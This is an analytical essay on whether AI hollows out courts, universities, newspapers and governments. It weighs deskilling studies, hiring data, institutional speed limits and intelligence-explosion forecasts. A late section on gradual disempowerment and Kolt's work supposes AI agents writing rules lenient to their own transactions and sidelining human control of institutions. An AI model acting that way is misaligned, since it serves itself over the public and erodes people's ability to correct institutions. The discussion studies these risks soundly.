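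Hartzog and Silbey contrast software, which risks nothing by disobeying, with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who broke his orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a computer error. Employees who can ask a chatbot that flatters them also have less reason to ask a colleague, or argue with one. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the more AI institutions use, the more rigid and less accepted they become, until they cannot survive.

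They illustrate this for each institution:

- Government: a taxpayer learns that she owes $100,000 because a new AI system says so, and nobody at the tax office knows how it reached the figure.
- Courts: a judge imposes a longer sentence than the prosecutor asked for because software calculated the best length in a way she cannot explain.
- Universities: students at Northeastern University lost faith in their teaching when AI took over part of a professor's work.
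- Newspapers: good reporting takes the courage to anger powerful people, which a machine lacks, and floods of cheap AI text make all news less credible.
- Civic life: people whose AI agents do the shopping meet their neighbours less, and lose habits of trust that the political scientist Robert Putnam thought were already declining.

The tax and sentencing examples are imaginary but persuasive, since almost anyone would object to a penalty without reasons. However, governments can impose unexplained penalties without advanced AI, as Australia did with software that averaged people's incomes. Governments could also require any system they buy to show which income it counted. The examples are good reasons to forbid unexplained decisions, but they don't show that AI must produce them.

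### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School in Boston, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, with courts that hold everyone to account and universities devoted to free inquiry. They concede that real institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman says they never examine how bad the problems are or where AI might reduce them.

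Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, writes in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025) that America's legal system works for disputes worth about $50,000 or more, and that most disputes are smaller. The family court in Massachusetts receives more than 100,000 filings a year, and about 75% involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to Suffolk University's *Dean Perlman Returns to National Jurist's "Most Influential" List* (2026). For people without a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot's imperfect advice is usually no advice, so it makes little sense to compare the chatbot with a good lawyer.

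Perlman's comparison only partly answers Hartzog and Silbey, because their claim is mainly about the long run. Suppose a court uses AI to halve its waiting times and serves everyone better for ten years, but its staff meanwhile lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong. Comparing the court with its former self in any of those years would show an improvement and miss the damage. The benefits Perlman hopes for are also unproven. AI has helped many more people to sue, but nobody has yet found that they win more often.

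Paul Horwitz, a law professor who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says they treat risk differently. Perlman weighs the harms and benefits of each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the harm so severe and irreversible that society should act before it is proven. Their approach makes more sense for harms that take longer to reverse. A university can bring back supervised exams within a year, but a profession that stopped training people would need decades to recover.

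Horwitz also doubts that AI started the loss of commitment to institutions. He traces it to earlier events, such as the 2020 staff revolt at the New York Times that ended with the opinion editor's departure. He calls AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire".

### All AI, or AI as companies build it now?

Hartzog and Silbey's definition of AI includes facial recognition and software that moderates online posts, as well as chatbots. The strength of their claim varies. At one point they say AI will seriously harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments", but their conclusion is about AI that institutions embrace fully and indiscriminately. Their abstract calls only "current AI systems" a death sentence.

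Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, admired the paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says its critique applies to current approaches, not to every possible AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the case for tools built for a single institution instead of general-purpose ones. If a tool built for a court could avoid the harms, then the harms come from how companies design AI and how institutions use it.

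The remedies Hartzog and Silbey propose also fit the narrower claim. They want bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, along with electoral reform and more local action. None of these would stop a judge from asking a chatbot to draft the reasons for a ruling.

They write that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain after a year in which it solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their two complaints about AI's work also change in opposite directions as models make fewer mistakes. Institutions lose less time on repairs, but their staff have more reason to stop doing the work themselves. The argument therefore depends increasingly on whether people lose the skills for work they hand over to AI.

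### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working alone after using AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5.

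That would be a serious loss for patients, but the software may not have caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial found that this kind of software did not improve detection, and it would be odd for doctors to come to depend on a tool that didn't help them.

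Experiments with learners are better controlled but much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly chose 191 of them to have GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution from it. Everyone did the last three alone. The GPT-5 group did worse on these and gave up more readily. The other group had just practised on 12 problems, so the result mostly confirms that people learn by practising. But novices lose that practice if an institution gives their work to AI.

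The same pattern appears in professional work. *Brainrot* (2026) reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some of them with AI. Those who used AI did not work significantly faster, and afterwards they understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it.

Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. Their later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used an assistant did not perform reliably better without it than people who had never had one, except for those who had explained their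 own thinking to it most. Yet users in general rated their unaided performance more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Staff may therefore not notice when they are losing a skill.

This evidence and the Turkish trial, in which pupils whose chatbot gave only hints did no worse in the exam, support a weaker premise than Hartzog and Silbey's. A tool that gives answers to people who are still learning does seem to hold them back, at least in the short run, but one that makes them think need not. There is hardly any evidence on experienced professionals such as judges and editors, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly points against lasting harm. Losing a skill also matters only if somebody still needs it. Few courts still need clerks who can copy a document by hand, but a court that uses AI to summarise evidence needs people who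 can tell a bad summary from a good one.

### Who trains the next expert?

Much professional training happens through routine work, and AI does a lot of that work well. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but their work only slightly better, with the weakest students gaining most. Such gains tempt law firms to hire fewer juniors, since a senior lawyer can now get the first draft of a memo from a model far better than GPT-4.

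The damage would appear late. Suppose a firm has 30 senior lawyers, one of whom retires each year. Juniors need eight years to become senior, and one in four stays that long, so the firm hires four a year. If it halves its intake, it saves two salaries in the first year and more in each year after, and for eight years it has as many senior lawyers as before. Then it starts to lose one every two years, and ten years later it has 25. It could try to hire experienced lawyers from its rivals, but they may have cut their intake too. Each firm has a reason to leave training to others, because it can poach the people they train.

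Employers seem to be hiring fewer juniors, although the reasons are disputed. In 2025 the Harvard researchers Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at American firms that had adopted generative AI, compared with firms that had not, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the adopters may have differed in other ways. The decline had not reached law by then. Ten months after graduating, 93.4% of American law graduates from 2024 had a job, the highest rate on record, but big firms recruit about two years ahead and had chosen many of them before AI could do much of a junior's work.

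Law schools are changing what they teach. Suffolk requires every first-year student to take a generative AI track in its legal practice skills course, according to the National Law Review. This should help graduates get a draft from AI and check it. Nobody will know until they have practiced for several years whether they also develop the judgment that earlier lawyers got from writing hundreds of drafts.

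### Do people trust work done with AI?

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI wears away respect between colleagues, citing a survey about "workslop", meaning AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received some, 54% thought the sender less creative than before, 50% less capable and 42% less trustworthy. But these are reactions to bad work, and someone who sent a colleague a careless report written without AI would presumably lose respect too.

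Trust in officials seems harder to move in either direction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an online experiment in Belgium in which telling citizens about the ethical use of AI in government hardly changed their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing views of the government, AI and privacy predicted their answers better. A distrusted government is therefore unlikely to gain much from publishing AI principles.

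In an experiment Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon reported in 2023, people trusted a news organisation less when its articles were labelled as written by AI, although they did not judge the articles less accurate. Listing the sources the AI had used removed most of this loss of trust. Newspapers that label AI text may therefore lose trust that others keep by saying nothing, which could help explain why so few disclose it.

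One experiment found that AI can increase acceptance of decisions people disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences with a policy issue. Other people can then explore these stories on a screen, next to the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised test with 181 people, every participant was given a decision that went against their preference. Those who had explored the stories found the process more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other people's views better. The test was small and participants had nothing at stake, but it is evidence against the claim that AI by its nature isolates people. The AI did interviews that would have cost too much to do by hand, and these let people hear from one another.

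### When judgment becomes cheap

The computer scientist Lauri Lovén thinks the danger lies in competition more than in decay. Economists have usually said that AI makes prediction cheap and so leaves human judgment as the scarce and valuable part. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, replies that AI now also ranks job applicants, reviews papers and drafts legal opinions. Judgment that looks competent has become cheap, and it is what courts and journals exist to produce, so they now compete with AI. Four other things become scarce:

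- Verification: somebody has actually checked the claim.
- Legitimacy: people accept that this body's judgment counts.
- Provenance: a record shows which model, data and people produced a text.
- Integration capacity: a community will accept only so much delegated thinking before it stops treating an institution's decisions as authoritative.

Lovén describes legitimacy as a shared stock. Decisions that turn out to be right add to it, and rulings or reviews that nobody checked use it up. An institution that uses too much keeps issuing decisions while the people it serves turn elsewhere, which is another way of being hollowed out without collapsing. He expects journals and other bodies that rely on reputation to suffer as their approval comes to mean less, and bodies with powers of enforcement to suffer from backlogs and from people gaming their rules. That is roughly what has happened so far,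 with degrees and peer review coming to mean less and courts and complaints offices facing backlogs and gaming.

The competition is also less equal than he suggests. A landlord and a tenant may accept a chatbot's opinion and never go to court, but if the landlord refuses to pay, only a court can make him. Verification also will not stay scarce where software can do it, as with mathematical proofs and legal citations. It remains laborious mainly where somebody has to find out what happened, as when a court questions a witness or a reporter interviews a frightened official.

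Integration capacity is the least familiar of the four. Lovén proposes ways to measure it, such as offering people a human-only track and counting how many choose it. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is already a rough test of this kind, since it is used only if both sides choose it. It had issued no awards by March 2026, but it was only a few months old, so this may reflect habit as much as distrust.

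His essay contains no data, but some of its proposals are practical. A licence could make a lawyer strictly liable for any AI-written work she signs, so clients could claim for mistakes without proving she was careless. That would give her a strong reason to check the work, and would address Hartzog and Silbey's complaint that nobody is accountable for what a machine decides.

### Text without the work behind it

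In June 2026 Perlman shared a law review article on the future of legal scholarship that Claude had written from his prompt in less than an hour, according to TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026). A few years earlier, such an article would have been evidence of months of reading. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what is lost when a text is no longer proof that somebody did the work. Meyer and Rowan used "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's official structure and its daily work. Here it means the gap between a text and the work of writing it.

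| What the work of writing does | Example | Who loses when AI writes instead | When they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence about the writer | An essay shows what a student knows | Teachers, editors, judges | At once |
| Develops the writer | Having to give reasons makes a judge think harder | Mostly novices, and later those who rely on them | Often years later |
| Gives the text its standing | An apology counts because the sender wrote it | The recipient | Only on learning how the text came about |

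A single text often does all three, so until AI, people never had to agree on which one mattered. American courts, for example, expect agencies to justify new rules at length. Some scholars value this because drafting the reasons makes officials think, and others because the effort shows that the agency really wants the rule. If an agency can draft its reasons in 20 minutes, the requirement serves neither purpose. Judges could look for another sign of commitment, such as how much political capital the agency has used on the rule, but that would not make its officials think harder.

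Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to address the loss of evidence first, because the people who mark, edit and judge feel it immediately and have the power to change the rules. Universities are doing that mostly by returning to supervised exams, which show what students know but don't make them spend weeks building an argument. Oral defences of written problem sets, like those at Cornell, can serve both purposes.

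If it proves too hard to check whether people did their own thinking, an institution may stop trying. An editor may decide that it doesn't matter whether the author did the thinking as long as the paper is good. Sometimes that is right, since a weather report doesn't need to teach its writer anything. In medicine it may be a mistake, because trainee doctors learn to reason about a patient partly by writing the notes that hospitals now leave to AI.

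The people who would lose most from such a change usually have the least say in it. Mathematicians are an exception, because Fields Medal winners have publicly defended understanding as the goal of their field. Trainee doctors and junior lawyers have no one as famous to speak for them, so Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour want institutions to give them a formal role in deciding which work people should keep doing themselves.

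## What if the change is far faster than any before?

Redesigned forms, supervised exams and a formal role for trainees all take years to arrange, so they help only if institutions have that long. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that they may not. They ask readers to imagine getting, within ten years, all the technology the world would have by 2125 if progress continued at the last century's rate.

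The number of human scientists grows slowly, but the thinking that AI models do grows more than twentyfold a year, according to Forethought's summary of the paper. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as all human scientists together one year, it would do 20% as much the next year and 400% as much the year after. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid progress even if computing power stopped growing, algorithms improved more slowly and AI never improved itself. But their forecast requires AI to replace human researchers in most fields, including those that depend on laboratories, factories and patients.

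Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. At ten times the speed, that would have taken eight months. Governments then took another 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If technology had sped up tenfold but diplomacy had not, 230 years' worth of inventions would have arrived in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions this important, about new weapons or AI-enabled autocracy, to come in quick succession.

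### How fast is AI moving?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before the training that turns them into assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) measures this with perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of these scores. The lines fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

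This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the gains came from training after the first stage, which perplexity does not capture. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects catching up, and the pace may not last.

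Anthropic has also sped up. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

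The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic may have made the same jump that OpenAI made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistants then. The evidence therefore supports a rough doubling of speed at one leading company, for disputed reasons. That is far short of a century of progress in a decade, though the early part of such a decade might look the same.

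Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies if AI did cause it. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling the pace of overall progress means finding better methods two to three times as fast. That takes both experiments and people. If the two matter equally, people have to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. So even in a company built around AI, making researchers ten times faster might only double the pace of overall progress.

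### Who sets the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a similar limit across society. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even electricity and the internet were "normal" in this sense, however much they changed society.

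They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. AI has done far better where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but the century-in-a-decade forecast needs both kinds of work. Agents improve within months, though, so a test from mid-2026 is only weak evidence about 2028.

Slow organisations protect society only from changes that need their permission. Doctors cannot prescribe a new drug until a regulator approves it, but nobody had to approve chatbots before people used them to write complaints to ombudsmen, file lawsuits or get the news. These changes reached public offices, courts and newspapers within about three years. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right that a ministry will take ten years to reorganise itself, such changes could put it in trouble within three.

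### Why a tenfold tool does not make a tenfold office

Suppose a ministry needs 400 days to decide whether cosmetic clinics should have a licence. Its staff spend 240 of those days reading and drafting, and the law sets aside the other 160 for steps such as public comment. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times faster, that work takes 24 days and the whole procedure takes 184. If AI does that work instantly, the procedure still takes 160 days.

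In general, if F is the fixed time, V is the time that tools can shorten, and s is how many times faster the tools make it:

new time = F + V / s

The procedure can become at most (F + V) / F times as fast, which is 2.5 times here. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers in 1967. The first tenfold speedup of V saves the ministry 216 days, and all later speedups of V together can save only 24 more. After the first tenfold speedup, halving the fixed time would save 80 days.

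| Fixed time | Length | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on an American federal rule | Usually 30 to 60 days | Find out about the rule and object |
| Start of most American federal rules after publication | At least 30 days | Change what they do to comply |
| Reply to an American federal lawsuit | 21 days | Find a lawyer and collect the facts |
| Appeal in an American federal civil case | 30 days, or 60 if the government is a party | Decide whether to go on |
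| University term | 10 to 15 weeks | Practise, forget and practise again |
| British general election campaign | 25 working days | Compare the parties |
| Change to Sweden's constitution | Two votes, with a general election in between | Replace the members who voted for it |

Elections also run on a longer cycle. American voters can replace the House of Representatives every two years. If ten years' worth of change happened between two elections, most of a member's votes that term could be on matters that no candidate had mentioned.

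### Which delays do a job?

Delays can be sorted by whether anyone outside the office does something useful during the wait. Nobody does while a finished draft sits for 70 days in a minister's in-tray. During a comment period, though, a clinic owner can hear about the rule from a supplier, work out that it would cost her £9,000 a year and write to say so. If 70 of the ministry's 160 fixed days were idle, removing them would cut the procedure to 114 days without shortening her time to respond.

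Some useful delays could also shrink. An AI agent could tell the clinic owner about the rule on the day it appears and explain it in five minutes. She would still need time to talk to her partner, ask other owners what they plan to do and perhaps change her mind. Other delays are useful only by accident. In 1861, news of the *Trent* affair took weeks to cross the Atlantic, which gave tempers time to cool. Such delays are the easiest to remove by mistake because no rule mentions them.

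The development of Covid-19 vaccines shows how to distinguish delays that can be shortened from those that can't. Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, but regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies saved months by overlapping the stages of their trials and making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, at the risk of wasting money if it failed. The American regulator still asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, because spending more doesn't make side effects appear sooner.

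### The case for a slow university

Munger thinks universities are partly meant to be slow. He borrows the writer Stewart Brand's idea of pace layers, in which a healthy society has parts that change at different speeds and the slow parts steady the fast ones. A degree takes about four years, a doctorate six, and tenure another six to eight. Tenure lets a professor spend years on a randomised trial of a policy and report that it did nothing, because she cannot lose her job for a disappointing result. A firm that has to please investors every quarter would find that harder.

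Slow institutions may also be harder to destroy. Munger compares the Aztec Empire, which was powerful but collapsed when it lost its centre, with Oxford, which is older and has many colleges rather than a single centre that an enemy could destroy. He doesn't defend academics' present habits, though, and worries that they will ban AI to protect their way of life and become a kind of dockworkers' union for knowledge.

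A slow layer steadies a fast one only if the fast one has to answer to it, which weakens his case. A company that breaks the law quickly may still face a slow judge, who can order it to pay damages. A university has no such power. Suppose education researchers begin a six-year trial of an AI tutor in 2027. By 2033 schools will have replaced the tutor several times, and ministers will have decided whether to pay for it without seeing the result. To inform such decisions in time, the researchers could publish interim results and test something that lasts longer than a product, such as whether pupils learn more when a tutor withholds answers.

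### How fast institutions moved in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent measure of how fast institutions can change when they have to. The University of Washington stopped teaching in person on 9 March 2020, three days after announcing the change, and most American universities followed within a few weeks. Texas courts had never held a civil hearing by video before the pandemic but held 1.1 million remote civil and criminal hearings in its first year, the Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2021. The British government introduced a bill of more than 300 pages on 19 March, and it became law six days later. The European Parliament voted remotely on 26 March, and British MPs did so in May.

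Many of these changes did not last. British MPs were queuing to vote in person again by June 2020, and the US House of Representatives ended voting by proxy in January 2023. The share of American students taking all their courses online rose from about 17% in 2019 to about 45% in the autumn of 2020, then fell to about a quarter by 2022. Courts kept video mostly for short hearings. The US Supreme Court, which had long refused to broadcast its arguments live, began to do so in May 2020 and has continued.

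During the pandemic, institutions changed quickly where they could do the same work through another medium. Lecturers still taught, and judges still heard both sides and gave reasons, but they did it by video. Procedures that needed people in one room slowed down or stopped. English criminal courts paused jury trials for about two months, and their backlog grew from about 41,000 cases in March 2020 to about 61,000 in June 2021. It passed 75,000 in 2025, though by then there were other causes too.

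AI would test institutions differently from the pandemic. In 2020 everyone could see the emergency, video software already existed, and most people expected to go back to their old routines. In the scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, institutions would have to change how they decide as well as where they meet, and the next change would arrive before they had finished adapting to the last. The six-day law suggests that legislatures can act in time, but not that members can read what they pass.

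### Institutions that no longer need people

The surest way for institutions to keep up with fast machines is to let machines make the decisions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain the danger of this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. A government needs workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out orders and soldiers to obey. Any of them can refuse, which gives people influence besides their votes. If AI does the work, the institution loses a reason to care what people want, even if no AI plots against anyone. Competition also pushes institutions to replace people, because an agency or country that keeps them in every step falls behind those that don't.

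Mass refusal to pay helped end Britain's poll tax. The tax began in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. Millions of people did not pay it, courts and councils could not pursue them all, and the government replaced it in 1993. The tax might have survived if software had traced every non-payer and taken the money from their wages the next day.

An institution in this condition could pass the usual tests of survival. The court would still exist and settle disputes within a week, and people would obey its judgments, but they would have lost the ability to change it.

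Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, applies the worry to the legal system. He expects AI agents to act in ways that the law has to govern, to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and to help write and enforce the rules. Some of this has begun. Anthropic's "constitution", which guides the behaviour of its model Claude, lists several Claude models among its authors.

Kolt describes several ways law made at machine speed could stop working as law. Rules could change faster than people can learn them, or demand precautions that only a machine can take. Judgments could use reasoning that nobody can follow. The agents that draft and interpret a statute may run on the same company's model, so they could share a mistake that an independent judge would have caught. An agent that helps write financial rules could make them lenient towards its own transactions. Perfect enforcement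 could also make bad laws harder to change, because people often get them changed by breaking them in public or challenging them in court, and they might be punished before they could do either.

Some of these dangers are easier to limit than others. A rule that no law takes effect until 30 days after publication, as is already normal for American regulations, would stop laws from changing overnight. American federal regulations alone fill more than 180,000 pages, so few people know the law in detail now, and an AI adviser could help them know more of it. Kolt himself raises the objection that law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which are also more powerful than any person. He calls its record mixed and notes that corporations have used their legal rights to shape the law in their favour.

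Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has gaps. The state no longer relies on pensioners' labour, but they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. States that live on oil income are a rough precedent for states that do not need their people's labour. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals. That is some reassurance for established democracies, but oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, and a government with capable AI agents and robots might not.

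None of the institutions discussed here is close to this yet. Officials mostly use AI to read and write, and a person still signs. But it could happen without anyone deciding to remove people. If an AI drafts every judgment and the judge changes one in a thousand, a court short of money will eventually question paying for the judge.

### Emergency rules, public AI and limits on speed

Governments could write emergency procedures in advance. America's workplace safety agency can issue a temporary standard that takes effect at once, and must by law adopt a permanent one within six months. A similar timetable would roughly fit the example of the cosmetic clinics. A temporary rule lasting 190 days would cover the 184 days that the ministry needs for the full procedure with fast tools, so the public would still be heard, but after the temporary rule took effect. Courts would have to be able to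 hear challenges in the meantime. When the safety agency used this power in November 2021 to require vaccination or testing at large employers, the Supreme Court blocked the rule about ten weeks later.

Emergency powers could become normal. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it repeatedly for almost two years and then put versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. A decade of much faster change would increase this risk. If the ministry had to issue a temporary rule every month, and each lasted six months, about six would be in force at any time, each with its own consultation. A fixed expiry date and a required vote to renew would help, but only if legislators had time to consider each renewal.

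Another proposal is to slow AI down. Pachocki suggests that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is willing to work on shared measures but notes that perplexity does not capture the later stage of training, where models learn to do much of their useful work. Such limits would give courts and ministries more time only as a side effect, because the conditions for passing them concern what companies know about their models, not whether a benefits office can cope. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against treating present arrangements as what should be protected.

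Public AI capacity means that governments run their own models and employ people who understand them. This is possible, since Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, but such models trail the best commercial ones. A court that only needs to check summaries against the case file can probably manage with a weaker model, and a different model from the one that wrote the summary is less likely to repeat its mistakes. A weaker model would help the court much less against a company with far more capable agents.

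Expertise may be a better use of the money. METR's staff needed 11 weeks to examine one company, and they could not publish most of the evidence that convinced them. A legislature that wants to know whether it has ten years to adapt or two would need its own experts, with access to that evidence and the legal right to request it.
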